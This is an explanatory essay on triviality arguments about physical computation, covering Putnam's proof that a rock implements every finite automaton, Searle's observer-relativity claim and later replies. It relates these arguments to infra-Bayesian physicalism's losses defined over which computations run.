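# Triviality arguments about computation and values defined over which computations run

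## Losses that depend on which computations run

A triviality argument about computation is an argument that almost any physical system runs almost any computation. If it succeeds, saying that a system computes something tells us almost nothing about it, because a rock or a pail of water computes the same thing. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 published the best-known arguments of this kind. Both argued against the claim that thinking is a kind of computation, which loses most of its interest if everything computes everything.

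Some people hold that whether an outcome is good or bad depends on which computations the physical world runs in it, not on the material that runs them. Suppose a surgeon replaced someone's brain cells one by one with circuits that pass on exactly the same signals. On this computationalist view of value, nothing that matters would be lost. The view requires facts about which programs run and which do not, and Putnam and Searle gave reasons to doubt that there are any nontrivial facts of this kind.

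### Automata and the things that run them

Mathematicians study computation in the abstract. They prove theorems about algorithms and idealized machines, and the theorems hold whether or not anyone builds the machines. Engineers and brain scientists deal with concrete computation, which happens in laptops and, if the scientists are right, in brains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) presents the gap between the two as a problem, because it is unclear how a physical system can perform something that belongs to a mathematical formalism. Philosophers call the relation between a physical system and a computation it runs *implementation*. Some authors use "realizes" or "instantiates" for the same relation.

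The simplest abstract machine to think with is a *finite automaton*, which has finitely many states and a rule that gives the next state. Take three states, Red, Green and Amber, and the rule that Red leads to Green, Green to Amber and Amber back to Red. Started in Red, this automaton goes round the cycle for ever. It has no inputs. A version with inputs consults a signal at each step, say from a sensor that detects waiting cars:

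| Present state | Next state if no car waits | Next state if a car waits |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Red | Green |
| Green | Amber | Amber |
| Amber | Red | Red |

The table is the whole automaton. Nothing in it mentions lamps or electricity.

To find the first, inputless automaton in a physical object, one needs a *mapping*, which assigns the object's physical states to the automaton's states. Suppose a motor turns a wheel by a third of a turn each minute. The mapping assigns the wheel's state to Red when a painted mark on its rim is in the first third of the circle, Green when it is in the second, and Amber when it is in the last. The mark can occupy infinitely many positions, so the mapping groups infinitely many physical states into three. The wheel implements the automaton because it always goes from Red to Green to Amber and back to Red, as the rule requires. In symbols, if *f* is the mapping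 and physical state *p* is followed by *p′*, then *f*(*p′*) must be the state that the rule gives for *f*(*p*).

Peter Godfrey-Smith named this the simple mapping account, and it goes back to Putnam's early work on minds and machines. *What does it mean for a system to compute?* (2025) uses the same basic idea, defining the computation a system performs through maps between the system's evolution and an abstract machine's.

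Without further conditions, though, the account is very easy to satisfy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun, passing through the temperatures T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map the first and third temperatures to 0 and the other two to 1, the rock runs through the sequence 0101, and under this account it implements a NOT gate (a circuit element that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0) whose output feeds back into it. If we map the same four temperatures to Red, Green, Amber and Red, the rock implements the traffic light as well. Most people feel that this is cheating. Several philosophers have based their replies on the fact that a rock at temperature T in the evening would cool down, while the wheel would move on to Green from any Red position at any hour.

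### Why define a loss over programs

A *loss function* gives each outcome a number that measures how bad it is, so an agent with that loss function prefers outcomes with lower numbers. A *loss over computations* depends on which programs run, and sometimes also on what they output. A crude example is a loss that equals 0 if a certain program runs somewhere in the universe and 1 otherwise.

What a computation outputs is a different sort of fact from whether it runs. The product of 7 and 9 is 63 whatever the universe contains, though an agent with limited time may have to guess the results of harder calculations. Whether anything in the universe computes that product depends on physics. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* gives the example of a passionate kiss in a thunderstorm. Given a complete description of your brain's neurons, there is a precise answer to how your brain would respond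 to the exact sensory inputs of that kiss, even if the kiss never happens. On the computationalist view, you have had the experience if the universe has run the computation.

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel built infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), a formal theory of agents based on losses of this kind. It describes an agent that is part of the world it models, whereas the usual theories separate the agent from its environment and define the loss as a function of the agent's observations and actions. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an interview with Filan for the podcast AXRP, Kosoy objects to the usual loss because people care about things they never observe. She cares about a person's suffering even if she does not see the person, and an agent that wants paperclips also wants the ones in the next room.

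If the loss is instead written in terms of physical things, the agent needs a rule for translating it into the terms of each physical theory it considers. An agent may begin with a theory of solid bodies, move on to atoms and end up with quantum fields, and in IBP every hypothesis about physics comes with its own set of possible physical states. Quantum field theory has no term for paperclips, so an agent whose loss depends on paperclips would need a rule that identifies them among the fields.

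Such rules are long and messy, which is a problem for an agent that is supposed to favour simple hypotheses. They also make absurd laws about paperclips easy to state, because a hypothesis that includes such a rule already has a term for paperclips. Kosoy and Appel imagine a hypothesis on which the fine-structure constant, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, doubles if all the paperclips are red. Stated in terms of fields alone, that law would be so complicated that the agent would give it almost no credence. If the hypothesis already contains the translation rule, adding the law takes only a few more words.

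A loss over programs still makes sense after an agent changes its mind about physics, because a program that sorts a list is the same program in a universe of quarks and in a universe of strings. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* also points out that losses over computations all share one domain, which makes it easy to define what it means for two agents to want the same thing. This is hard to define if each agent's loss is a function of its own observations and actions, since agents with different sensors and limbs then have losses over different domains.

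The translation problem partly remains. A theory of fields does not list the programs that the fields run, and if somebody had to supply a mapping by hand for each new theory, the agent would be no better off than it was with paperclips. Kosoy and Appel propose to extract the list from every hypothesis by the same mathematical operation, which they call the bridge transform. The agent's values then depend on what counts as implementing a computation, an old question that philosophers had mostly asked about minds, where before they depended on translation rules.

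### What the agent cares about

Kosoy and Appel's simplest case is a selfish agent, which is a program that takes a history of observations and actions as input and outputs the next action. For this agent, seeing a red room means that the universe runs its program on an input that records a red room. A selfish loss therefore depends on which inputs the agent's program receives. In the interview with Filan, Kosoy described an agent that wants the universe to run it on an input recording a nice bath and tasty food. A kinder agent could want the same for programs that represent other people, or it could treat a whole society, including its members' interactions, as one large computation and prefer some ways it could run to others.

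Another of their agents cares about gliders in the Game of Life. The Game of Life is a grid of cells, each live or dead. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its neighbours. A glider is a small pattern of live cells that travels across the grid. This agent wants the universe to run the computation that advances a glider-rich grid from one step to the next.

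The values of an agent that wants diamonds can be defined in the same way. One picks a theory of physics in which "diamond" has a clear meaning, perhaps classical chemistry or non-relativistic quantum mechanics with a description of the molecular structure. The agent then wants the universe to run simulations of that physics that contain a lot of diamond. Kosoy and Appel regard the choice of theory as a matter of definition. Two definitions that agree about our universe might disagree about another, and neither would be the correct one.

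Kosoy told Filan that for an agent whose loss depends on which computations run, "there is no difference between a thing and a simulation of the thing". Filan tested this with two worlds, one that runs on quantum mechanics and contains a simulation of a classical universe, and one that runs on classical mechanics and contains a computer simulating a quantum universe. Kosoy agreed that the agent's loss could not really differ between them. The agent also could not want chairs if physics turns out to be classical and sofas if it turns out to be quantum.

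How acceptable this is probably depends on the example. If a mind is a computation, then a simulated mind is a mind, and an agent that ignored its pain would be making a mistake. But a simulated diamond does not scratch glass, and calling it a diamond seems more like a decision than a discovery. Kosoy grants that people may find the commitment objectionable, but thinks they may also find it liberating, because they no longer have to worry about whether we live in a simulation.

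On the account in *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, it makes no difference in itself to the agent's loss whether a person's computation runs in a human brain, in a supercomputer under Siberia or in the agent's own mind, so an agent that works out in full detail how a tortured person would respond brings about the torture. The agent can still use rules of thumb to conclude that torture would be terrible, because a rough estimate does not run the whole computation.

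IBP also gives no weight to the number of copies. Kosoy argues for this by imagining two servers in separate rooms that run the same program, which look like two copies. If the servers are moved into one room and then replaced with a single machine that computes every byte twice to guard against errors, it is unclear when two copies became one. She concludes that, for a given history of observations, the universe either runs the program or does not.

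### Limited and unlimited pancomputationalism

An agent that wants diamonds should count a diamond in a jeweller's window, even though no computer is simulating it. The agent's loss can count that diamond only if the carbon atoms run the computation of their own behaviour simply by behaving as they do. The loss therefore requires a broad notion of implementation, on which natural processes compute. Some philosophical accounts are too strict for this purpose. The mechanistic account, for instance, restricts computation to systems whose parts have the function of computing, and on that account an ordinary diamond computes nothing.

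*Pancomputationalism* is the claim that every physical system computes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two versions. According to *limited pancomputationalism*, every system performs at least one computation, and which ones it performs depends on its objective properties. According to *unlimited pancomputationalism*, every system performs every computation, or at least every sufficiently complex system performs a vast number of very different ones. *Physical Computing* (2022) makes the same distinction but restricts the unlimited version to computations that the system can be mapped to. The example of the warming rock shows that this restriction is weak.

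A loss over computations is compatible with the limited version, because a rock and a laptop can both compute but compute different things, and an agent can prefer one computation to the other. Critics object that even the limited version attributes too many computations to physical systems. One can model a galaxy as a grid of cells at many resolutions and time steps, and the galaxy then seems to perform all of those computations at once. This may be a problem for someone who wants computation to explain what is special about brains, but it need not be one for the agent, as long as none of those computations is a program the agent cares about.

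Suppose, as the unlimited version claims, that a rock runs every program. Then it runs the selfish agent's program on the input that records a warm bath, and on every input that records agony. It also runs grids with and without gliders, and histories of physics with and without diamonds. Everything the agent wants and everything it fears is already running, and will keep running whatever the agent does, so it has no reason to prefer one action to another. Putnam claimed to have proved something close to this, that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argues that the proof fails, but he also thinks it exposed how poorly anyone understood implementation.

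## Putnam's proof that every open system realizes every automaton

Putnam's proof that every ordinary open system implements every finite automaton appeared in a short appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, for example through light or gravity. Rocks, walls and pails of water are open systems.

### The theory Putnam wanted to refute

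Putnam had helped invent the theory he was attacking. In the 1960s, he proposed in *The Nature of Mental States* that pain is "a functional state of a whole organism" rather than a physical or chemical state of the brain. A functional state is defined by the inputs and earlier states that lead to it and the outputs and later states that it leads to. *Computational functionalism* identifies this pattern of relations with the table of an automaton, so anything that implements the right automaton has a mind.

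Part of the theory's appeal was that creatures with very different bodies could be in the same mental state. Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, explains that Putnam came to see this flexibility as a problem as well as an advantage, because the notion of implementation that lets an automaton run in many kinds of material may let it run in every kind. Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, quote Putnam's statement of the problem, which is that organisms do have functional organizations, but they have "too many".

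If implementing the right automaton is enough to have a mind, as functionalism holds, and every object implements every automaton, then rocks and hurricanes have minds. Putnam assumed that they don't and concluded that functionalism is wrong. He was not discussing what makes outcomes good or bad.

Others had noticed the problem before Putnam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces it to Ian Hinckfuss's example of a pail of water, which William Lycan first discussed in print in 1981. Hinckfuss suggested that some of the huge number of microscopic processes in the water might, by chance, run a human program for a short time, given suitable correlations between tiny events in the water and the program's inputs, outputs and states. Putnam's argument didn't require chance or a great deal of activity, because he built the mapping to fit whatever the object happened to do.

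### Two principles about physics

Putnam began with two assumptions. One, his *Principle of Continuity*, says that electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous, except possibly at a finite or countably infinite set of points. He allowed the exceptions because he treated the sources of the fields as point particles. Chrisley notes in *Why Everything Doesn't Realize Every Computation* that the principle appears to assume classical physics, as Putnam admitted.

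Putnam's *Principle of Noncyclical Behavior* is that an ordinary open system is never in the same maximal state, meaning its complete physical state, at two different times. He reasoned that every such system receives signals from natural clocks, such as the solar system or radioactive atoms, and that nothing can shield it from all of them. A rock may look the same at 12:00 and at 12:01, but the Moon has moved in the meantime and pulls on it slightly differently. Putnam did not claim that this principle was a law of nature, only that it was true of ordinary macroscopic systems.

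Chrisley doubts that outside signals keep every open system from repeating itself. A system midway between two clocks might receive signals that cancel out, and signals can also decay or meet obstacles. He also imagines a simple switch that receives identical pulses and flips between two states forever, so its state does not record how many it has received. Chalmers accepts that cancellation could produce a cycle but does not think this matters much, since it would be nearly as bad if every system that does not repeat itself implemented every automaton. Chalmers seems right, because an exact repetition would require every particle and field in the rock to return to its earlier condition, and a few exceptional switches would do little to defend functionalism.

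### Seven minutes in the life of a rock

Putnam considered an arbitrary system from 12:00 to 12:07 and divided the period into seven one-minute intervals. Suppose the system is a rock. We can picture each of its possible maximal states as a point in an abstract space called phase space. As the rock changes, its state traces a path through this space. The stretch of path from 12:00 to 12:01 is the region s₁, the next minute's stretch is s₂, and so on up to s₇. Each region includes the instant at which its interval begins but not the instant at which it ends, so at exactly 12:01 the rock is in s₂. Since the rock never returns to a maximal state, no point belongs to two regions.

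Putnam's example was an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Starting in A, it goes through ABABABA. He defined the physical state that corresponds to A as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and the one that corresponds to B as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆". The rock is therefore in A for the first minute, in B for the next, and so on until 12:07, as the automaton's rule requires.

The same rock during the same seven minutes can also implement a cycle of three states, in which A leads to B, B to C and C back to A. We only have to group the regions differently.

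| Interval | Region | Two-state automaton | Three-state cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | s₁ | A | A |
| 12:01–12:02 | s₂ | B | B |
| 12:02–12:03 | s₃ | A | C |
| 12:03–12:04 | s₄ | B | A |
| 12:04–12:05 | s₅ | A | B |
| 12:05–12:06 | s₆ | B | C |
| 12:06–12:07 | s₇ | A | A |

For the cycle, A is "s₁ or s₄ or s₇", B is "s₂ or s₅" and C is "s₃ or s₆". The rock passes from A to B when s₂ follows s₁ and when s₅ follows s₄, from B to C when s₃ follows s₂ and when s₆ follows s₅, and from C to A when s₄ follows s₃ and when s₇ follows s₆. Every transition follows the rule. If we write Red, Green and Amber for A, B and C, this is the traffic light again, but this time the rock does not have to warm up.

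The recipe works for any automaton without inputs. The automaton goes through states q₁, q₂, q₃ and so on, with its rule turning each state into the next. The mapping *f* assigns q₁ to s₁, q₂ to s₂, and so on. When the rock moves from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁, the mapped state changes from qᵢ to qᵢ₊₁, as the rule requires. The simple mapping account requires nothing more. If the automaton needs a million steps, we can divide the same seven minutes into a million intervals.

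Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replaces the rock with a counter like a car's milometer. Its successive readings are all different, and he groups readings 1 and 4, 2 and 5, and 3 and 6 to obtain a three-state cycle. The example shows that any series of distinct states is enough for the proof, because the pattern comes from the grouping.

Regions with different labels must not overlap. Chrisley points out that if s₂ and s₃ shared a maximal state, a rock in that state would be in both A and B, but an automaton can be in only one state at a time. An overlap between s₁ and s₃ would not affect the two-state example, because both regions count as A, but it would be a problem for the three-state cycle, in which their labels differ.

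Some critics object that Putnam's states change with time. Chalmers replies that they have misread the proof, because Putnam used clock times only to pick out the regions, whose membership is then fixed. If the rock somehow returned to one of the maximal states in s₁ next Tuesday, it would be in A then too.

Not every string of labels corresponds to an automaton whose states are those labels. Hemmo and Shenker divide the evolution of a system into eight successive states and show that one grouping of them gives 10101010 while another gives 11110000. An automaton with only the states 0 and 1 could not produce the second string, because 1 would have to lead sometimes to 1 and sometimes to 0. A larger automaton could produce it by printing a symbol at each step. Putnam avoided this problem by choosing the automaton first and then grouping the regions to match.

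### Which premises carry the weight

The proof has five premises:

1. Electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous, apart from isolated exceptions.
2. The system is never in the same maximal state twice during the period.
3. Any collection of physical states, however dissimilar, may count as one state of an automaton.
4. A system implements an automaton during a period if the states it actually goes through match a run of that automaton.
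5. Each of the grouped states causes the next, in the sense of "cause" that suits mathematical physics.

Putnam used continuity only to argue that the states cause one another, so the table above would still be correct without it. The theorem would also still apply to every system that doesn't repeat itself, even if we dropped the assumption that no system does.

Free grouping is much harder to give up. Without it, the rock would still pass through s₁ to s₇ in order, so it would implement an automaton that passes through seven states in a row. But it could not implement the traffic light, or any other automaton that returns to an earlier state, because the rock never does. The mapped sequence repeats only because we join several regions with "or" to define a single automaton state. The rock's conditions just after noon, at 12:03 and at 12:06 need not share anything that its condition at 12:01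 lacks. Several later philosophers have therefore proposed limits on which states one may group together.

The proof also assumes that a system implements an automaton if its actual behavior matches one run of the automaton. Putnam built his mapping from what the rock did between 12:00 and 12:07, so it doesn't cover what the rock would have done if someone had thrown it into a pond at 12:02. Chalmers's central objection is that an automaton's rule also covers what would have happened if the run had gone differently.

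Shagrir reduces triviality arguments of this kind to two claims. The first is that every physical object can be mapped to every automaton in a way that preserves the order of its states, and the second is that implementation requires only such a mapping. Putnam argued at length for the first claim, and most of his critics reject the second. If mapping one run is enough for implementation, his construction is hard to dispute.

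### Why each state is supposed to cause the next

A sequence of states can match a rule by coincidence, but Putnam wanted to show that being in A causes the rock to pass into B. This is difficult because A consists of several scattered regions. Someone who knows only that the rock is in A does not know whether it is in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, so they cannot use the laws of physics to calculate what it will do.

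Putnam dealt with this by proving a lemma that a system's boundary at one time never fits its interior at another. Signals from a natural clock form a kind of image on a rock's surface and another inside it. If the rock's surface at 12:00 were combined with its interior at 11:00, the surface would carry an image of a clock that reads 12, and the material just beneath it would carry an image of a clock that reads 11. The fields would have to jump along the whole surface. Because a surface contains uncountably many points, this jump would violate the Principle of Continuity.

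Suppose we tell a being with unlimited mathematical ability that the rock is in A halfway through the third minute, and describe the conditions on its surface then. Only one of the maximal states in A fits those conditions, so the being can work out the rock's exact state. The being still cannot predict the fourth minute, because the rock is an open system and something outside it may affect it, such as a cloud covering the sun or a hammer blow. Putnam therefore also gave the being the boundary conditions at later times. With those and the laws of nature, it can calculate how the rock evolves and find that it passes into B.

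Physicists often make calculations of this kind. To predict the temperature inside a slab of stone, they need its internal temperature at the start and its surface temperature throughout the period. But Chalmers argues that Putnam was not entitled to the later boundary conditions. If A causes B, the rock's state during one minute, perhaps together with its surroundings in that minute, should settle its state during the next. Supplying the boundary conditions for the next minute rules out every outside disturbance by stipulation. Chalmers finds this no more interesting than the observation that the rock's next state is fixed if we fix it.

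Putnam's lemma makes the problem worse. If each surface fits only one of the interiors that the rock has during the seven minutes, then the surface halfway through the fourth minute is enough to identify the rock's state at that moment. The being could tell that the rock was then in B without knowing anything about the third minute, when the rock was in the state that supposedly caused B.

The lemma is open to doubt because, as Chrisley objects, it requires the clock's image to differ at every moment, and by enough that no two images could meet without a jump. If a natural clock sends out identical pulses, the surface from one pulse may fit the interior from another, in which case the being could not tell which of the regions in A the rock occupied.

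Putnam claimed to have shown that A causes B only in the sense of causation common in mathematical physics, which he admitted was in some respects less reasonable than the everyday notion. In his example, a man named Smith drops a stone on a glass, and his face twitches at the same moment. Suppose that the boundary conditions allow only two histories, one in which Smith drops the stone and twitches and one in which he does neither. A mathematically omniscient observer could then predict from the twitch that the glass would break. The formalism does not distinguish this connection from the one between the falling stone and the broken glass.

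Most people would say that Smith's twitch did not break the glass, because the glass would have broken without it. Putnam replies that this judgement depends on which possible situations we compare with the actual one. Here we choose one in which Smith does not twitch but still drops the stone. Putnam thinks this choice presupposes a measure of similarity between possible worlds that is at least as obscure as the notion of computation it is meant to clarify. Chrisley answers that Putnam's own account also uses possibilities, since it refers to the possible histories of a system. But it treats all of them equally, so it cannot distinguish a cause from a coincidence.

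### Automata with inputs and outputs

Putnam's proof covers only automata without inputs and outputs, and he recognized that it does not extend directly to the rest. A rock has no keyboard or printer, and we cannot choose what counts as an input or output as freely as we choose what counts as an internal state. Chrisley notes that his office wall does not implement an automaton whose output is a character on a video screen, because changes in the wall do not affect what appears on the screen.

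Putnam therefore defended a weaker claim, that any system with the right inputs and outputs implements the automaton. He imagined an object that receives the string "111111" at 12:00 and prints "11" at 12:07. Some mathematically possible machine would produce the same output from that input by going through a series of states, one for each minute. The object also goes through physical states during those seven minutes, so we can divide the period as before, map the object's state during each minute to the machine's state during that minute, and use "or" to join the regions mapped to the same machine state. On this mapping, the object has gone through the machine's internal states and produced the correct output.

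The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for any input and output, infinitely many automata produce that output from that input, and on Putnam's argument the object implements all of them. Chalmers illustrates how different these automata can be. One prints zero whatever number it receives. Another exhaustively calculates whether its number is prime, printing zero at every step and again at the end, whatever the answer. If Putnam is right, a device that only prints zeros also tests numbers for primality, as long as its internal condition keeps changing.

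This result is almost as damaging to functionalism as the full theorem. Behaviourists held that having a mind is just being disposed to behave in certain ways, and functionalists thought they had improved on this by also taking account of what happens inside. If everything that behaves as though it had a certain internal organization thereby has it, the improvement disappears, and Putnam concluded that functionalism "would imply behaviorism".

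The example does not quite support that conclusion, because it concerns what an object does on one occasion, whereas a disposition covers many occasions. Chrisley compares a program that calculates the paths of spacecraft with a three-entry lookup table. The two systems behave identically if we run the program on exactly those three inputs, but they differ as soon as someone enters a fourth.

One could also try to recover the full theorem by not fixing the inputs and outputs in advance. As Chrisley describes it, if an automaton is supposed to receive the same input during the first and third minutes, we define that input as "the surface of the rock during the first minute or its surface during the third". In Bishop's version, marks on the rock encode the inputs and outputs. According to Shagrir, if inputs and outputs are whatever plays the right role in the automaton, we can map them as freely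 as internal states, and nearly every object implements every automaton again. If they must instead have particular physical properties, a rock and a brain may differ, but only in their inputs and outputs.

A functionalist can require that the inputs to a human mind arrive through something like nerves. But someone who defines a loss over computations wants it to apply unchanged in a universe with different physics, where there may be no nerves or keyboards, so the loss cannot list the physical events that count as inputs. Unless something else limits the mapping, the full theorem still applies to the loss, even when the programs it concerns have inputs and outputs.

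## Searle's claim that computation depends on an observer

Putnam's mapping from a rock to an automaton exists whether or not anyone writes it down, but John Searle argued that a mapping makes an object compute only if somebody uses it to interpret the object. He gave the argument in a March 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association, published as *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (Searle 1990), and developed it in his 1992 book *The Rediscovery of the Mind*. In the address he attacked cognitivism, his name for the view that the brain is a digital computer.

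Searle was already known for the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which someone carries out the steps of a program for understanding Chinese without understanding the language. He concluded that syntax, the purely formal handling of symbols, is not enough for meaning. At the time he assumed that computers handle symbols, but ten years later he argued that they do so only relative to an observer.

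### A wall that runs WordStar

Turing defined computation through a machine that writes and erases 0s and 1s on a tape. A laptop's circuits have only voltages, which engineers have agreed to treat as 0s and 1s, and almost anything else could be used instead. Searle mentions Ned Block's logic gates made of cats, mice and cheese, and Zenon Pylyshyn's pigeons trained to peck as a Turing machine. Unlike a carburettor, which has to produce a particular physical effect, a computer only needs states that someone can label 0 and 1 and that follow one another in the right order.

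One of Searle's two conclusions, the *wall claim*, is that the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern of molecular movements in it had the same structure as the program. A big enough wall would run every program, including any that the brain runs. In 1990 he said only that for every program, some sufficiently complex object runs it under some description. In his 1992 book he said that any sufficiently complex object does.

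According to the *observer claim*, syntax is not a physical feature like mass. Something is a 0 or a 1 only because an agent treats it that way, so computation is never "intrinsic" to a physical system.

Searle thought the observer claim was the deeper problem. He conceded that a stricter definition of computation could probably block the wall claim, for example by requiring causal relations among the program's states or a mechanism that people can program and control. But he thought an object could meet any such definition and still not compute. He wrote that we might discover a pattern of events in someone's brain that matches the text editor vi, but that the brain would be running vi only if some agent interpreted it that way. Similarly, we might find chair-shaped objects in nature, but they would not function as chairs until someone used or regarded them as chairs.

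The observer claim and the wall claim are easy to confuse. *Searle's Argument*, a course page from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, derives the observer claim from the premise that anything can be viewed as a manipulator of symbols. On that reconstruction, refuting the wall claim would also remove the support for the observer claim. Searle's own summary does not use that premise, so his observer claim could be true even if walls run no computations.

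The observer claim also differs from Putnam's theorem in what it implies about a universe that contains rocks but has never contained a mind. Putnam's theorem implies that every rock there implements every automaton, because the mappings exist, while Searle's claim implies that nothing there computes.

### Testing the observer claim

The core of Searle's summary is an argument in four steps:

1. On the standard definition, computation is the manipulation of symbols.
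2. Physics does not define what a symbol is, or when two things are the same symbol.
3. So we assign computation to physical systems and do not discover it in them.
4. So nobody could discover that the brain is intrinsically a digital computer.

Searle thought that the question of whether the brain is a computer had no clear sense, so he did not conclude that the brain is not a computer. In a later piece in The New York Review of Books, he allowed that someone might still give the question a clear sense.

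One can doubt the first step, because an automaton's table mentions states and transitions but no symbols. Searle replied that a physical state counts as a computational state only if someone assigns it a computational role. But he also granted that patterns of events are there for us to find, so a computationalist can define running a program as having the right pattern, which requires no observer. Searle could object that this is not what "computing" means, but an agent with a loss over computations need not care about the word. Similarly, someone who wants the universe to contain chair-shaped objects can get them even if nobody uses them as chairs. The agent's problem is then that the patterns may be too easy to find, which is the wall claim again.

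The move from the second step to the third is also weak. Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, points out that a property can be missing from physics without depending on people. A heart pumps blood whatever anyone thinks about it, although we probably cannot reduce the term "pump" to physics. Searle himself used the heart as an example of something that has its function intrinsically. White, in *Observer Relativity, Physical Properties and Computation*, argues that Searle mistook a fact about explanations for a fact about things. Whether an explanation works can depend on how we describe what it mentions. "The hot pan burned him" explains a burn, and "the blue pan burned him" does not, even if both describe the same pan. It does not follow that the pan's heat depends on an observer.

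The best evidence for Searle comes from very simple devices. Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, describes a circuit that outputs 5 volts if both of its inputs are at 5 volts, and otherwise outputs 0 volts. What it computes depends on which voltage we call 1:

| Input voltages | Output voltage | If 5 volts is 1 | If 5 volts is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
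| 5 and 0 | 0 | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 0 and 5 | 0 | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

If 5 volts counts as 1, the circuit computes AND, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If 5 volts counts as 0, it computes OR, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Neither labelling is contrived, and Curtis-Trudel notes that some early computers used the reverse of today's convention. Stricter rules about causes would not favour one labelling over the other, because the causes are the same in both columns.

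Preston accepts part of Searle's argument, that a device computes because at some point a person assigned binary digits to its states. He grants Ronald Endicott's objection to Searle that some ways of treating a thing are correct and others are not, but answers that we still have to choose between equally good assignments, and that it doesn't matter which we choose. Once someone has chosen, what the device computes is an objective matter, and nobody can change it just by thinking about the device differently. Preston compares this to money. Whether a piece of paper is currency depends on what a central bank did in the past, not on what the person holding it believes.

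### Copeland's labelling schemes

Searle never said which molecules in his wall matched WordStar. Jack Copeland constructed such a match in *What Is Computation?* (1996) and then argued that it should not count. Scheutz, in *Do Walls Compute After All?*, explains Copeland's account before criticizing it.

Copeland begins with a formal specification, a set of axioms that describe a type of machine and a program for it. A *labelling scheme* picks out parts of an object and gives a way to determine each part's label at any time. If the axioms are true of the object under that scheme, the object and the scheme together are a model of the specification. An object computes a function if some scheme makes it a model of a machine and program that compute the function. Searle's Theorem is Copeland's name for the claim that, for every specification, any object with enough distinguishable parts has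 a labelling scheme that makes it a model.

To build the scheme for a wall, we run WordStar on a real computer and record what each of its registers (small stores that each hold a number) contains at every step. We then choose a region of the wall for each register and divide the period into as many intervals as there were steps. If a register held 5 at the third step, we give the label "5" to whatever state its region is in during the third interval. The labels on the wall then change exactly as the contents of the registers did.

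Copeland found three faults in this. The real computer did all the computing, and we made up the labels afterwards from its record. The labels cover only the period of the recording. They also don't specify what the wall would have done if the user had pressed a different key. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the first fault with weather forecasting. Meteorologists run a program to find out how the weather will develop, so a labelling they could construct only after learning the result would be useless to them. Copeland therefore accepted only "honest" models, in which nobody made up the labels afterwards and the labelled object would also have behaved correctly in situations that did not occur.

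Scheutz replies that these two conditions do not exclude enough. He extends Putnam's construction to automata with inputs by using an object's boundary for the inputs and its interior for the states. We can use a wall to illustrate this, with the traffic light that responds to waiting cars as the automaton. We label the wall's interior Red during the first interval. If the first input is "car waiting", we give that label to the wall's surface during the same interval. In the table, Red with a car waiting leads to Green, so we label the interior Green during the second interval. If the next input is "no car", we label the interior Amber during the third. According to Putnam's principle, the surface is never in the same state twice, so no surface state needs two labels.

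Scheutz argues that this model is honest, because the recipe is fixed in advance for every possible series of inputs, rather than after the fact, and the laws of physics cause each state of the wall. He thinks it hardly makes sense to ask what the wall would have done with other inputs, since each labelling covers only one series, and he calls the condition about other inputs "vacuously satisfied". He also doubts that anyone should impose this condition, since a real PC stops working correctly in a strong magnetic field.

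A recipe fixed in advance may meet the letter of Copeland's first condition, but the wall in this example still does none of the computing. If we announce "no car" as the first input instead, the recipe labels the interior Red in the second interval, even if nothing about the wall has changed. The person who applies the labels looks up each transition in the table, just as the real computer did the computing in Copeland's case. The comparison with the PC also seems weak, because a magnetic field interferes with the machine, whereas the machine is meant to handle a different key press. Scheutz's example therefore makes Copeland's argument depend mostly on his condition about situations that did not occur. Scheutz himself concluded that philosophers still lacked an adequate theory of implementation. He did not take the example to revive Searle's Theorem.

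### Letting the context choose

Curtis-Trudel accepts for the sake of argument that every sufficiently sophisticated system implements every computation, but denies that this makes implementation trivial. He compares computing with counting. Gottlob Frege observed that a pile of playing cards has no number until we say what to count. The same pile is one pack and fifty-two cards, and with some ingenuity we could choose units that give almost any other number. Nobody concludes that counting is trivial, because a question about how many cards there are already specifies the unit.

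Curtis-Trudel proposes that implementation relates three things: a physical system, a computation and a labelling scheme. Putnam's rock implements every automaton, but it needs a different scheme for each. Once we fix the scheme, what the rock implements is an empirical question, and we can get it wrong.

The context of an inquiry usually gives good reasons to prefer some schemes. Engineers design digital circuits to have two stable voltages, so it makes sense to group a circuit's states by voltage. Neuroscientists group the brain's states by features they know matter there, such as firing rates, which rocks don't have. Under a suitable scheme, we can explain why a laptop takes time proportional to *n*² to sort *n* items by saying that it runs a particular sorting algorithm rather than a faster one. This explanation wouldn't work if the laptop ran every algorithm without qualification.

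Curtis-Trudel admits that people who use different schemes may talk past each other. A scheme suited to digital computers might imply that brains do not compute, and one suited to brains might imply that computers do not. He expects such misunderstandings to be rare and thinks people can usually resolve them by stating their schemes and purposes. He takes no position on whether any scheme is privileged by nature.

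### Changing the label instead of the world

Scientists can live with this because they choose a scheme to suit a purpose they already have. A loss defined over computations is supposed to supply that purpose. Suppose two agents have a loss of 0 if AND runs in a certain room and 1 otherwise, and the room contains only the circuit in the table. One agent reads 5 volts as 1 and the other reads it as 0. The first thinks the loss is 0 and the second thinks it is 1, and no measurement could settle the matter because they already agree about every voltage. If they could group a rock's states as freely as Putnam does, they could disagree in the same way about whether the rock runs a program that represents someone in agony.

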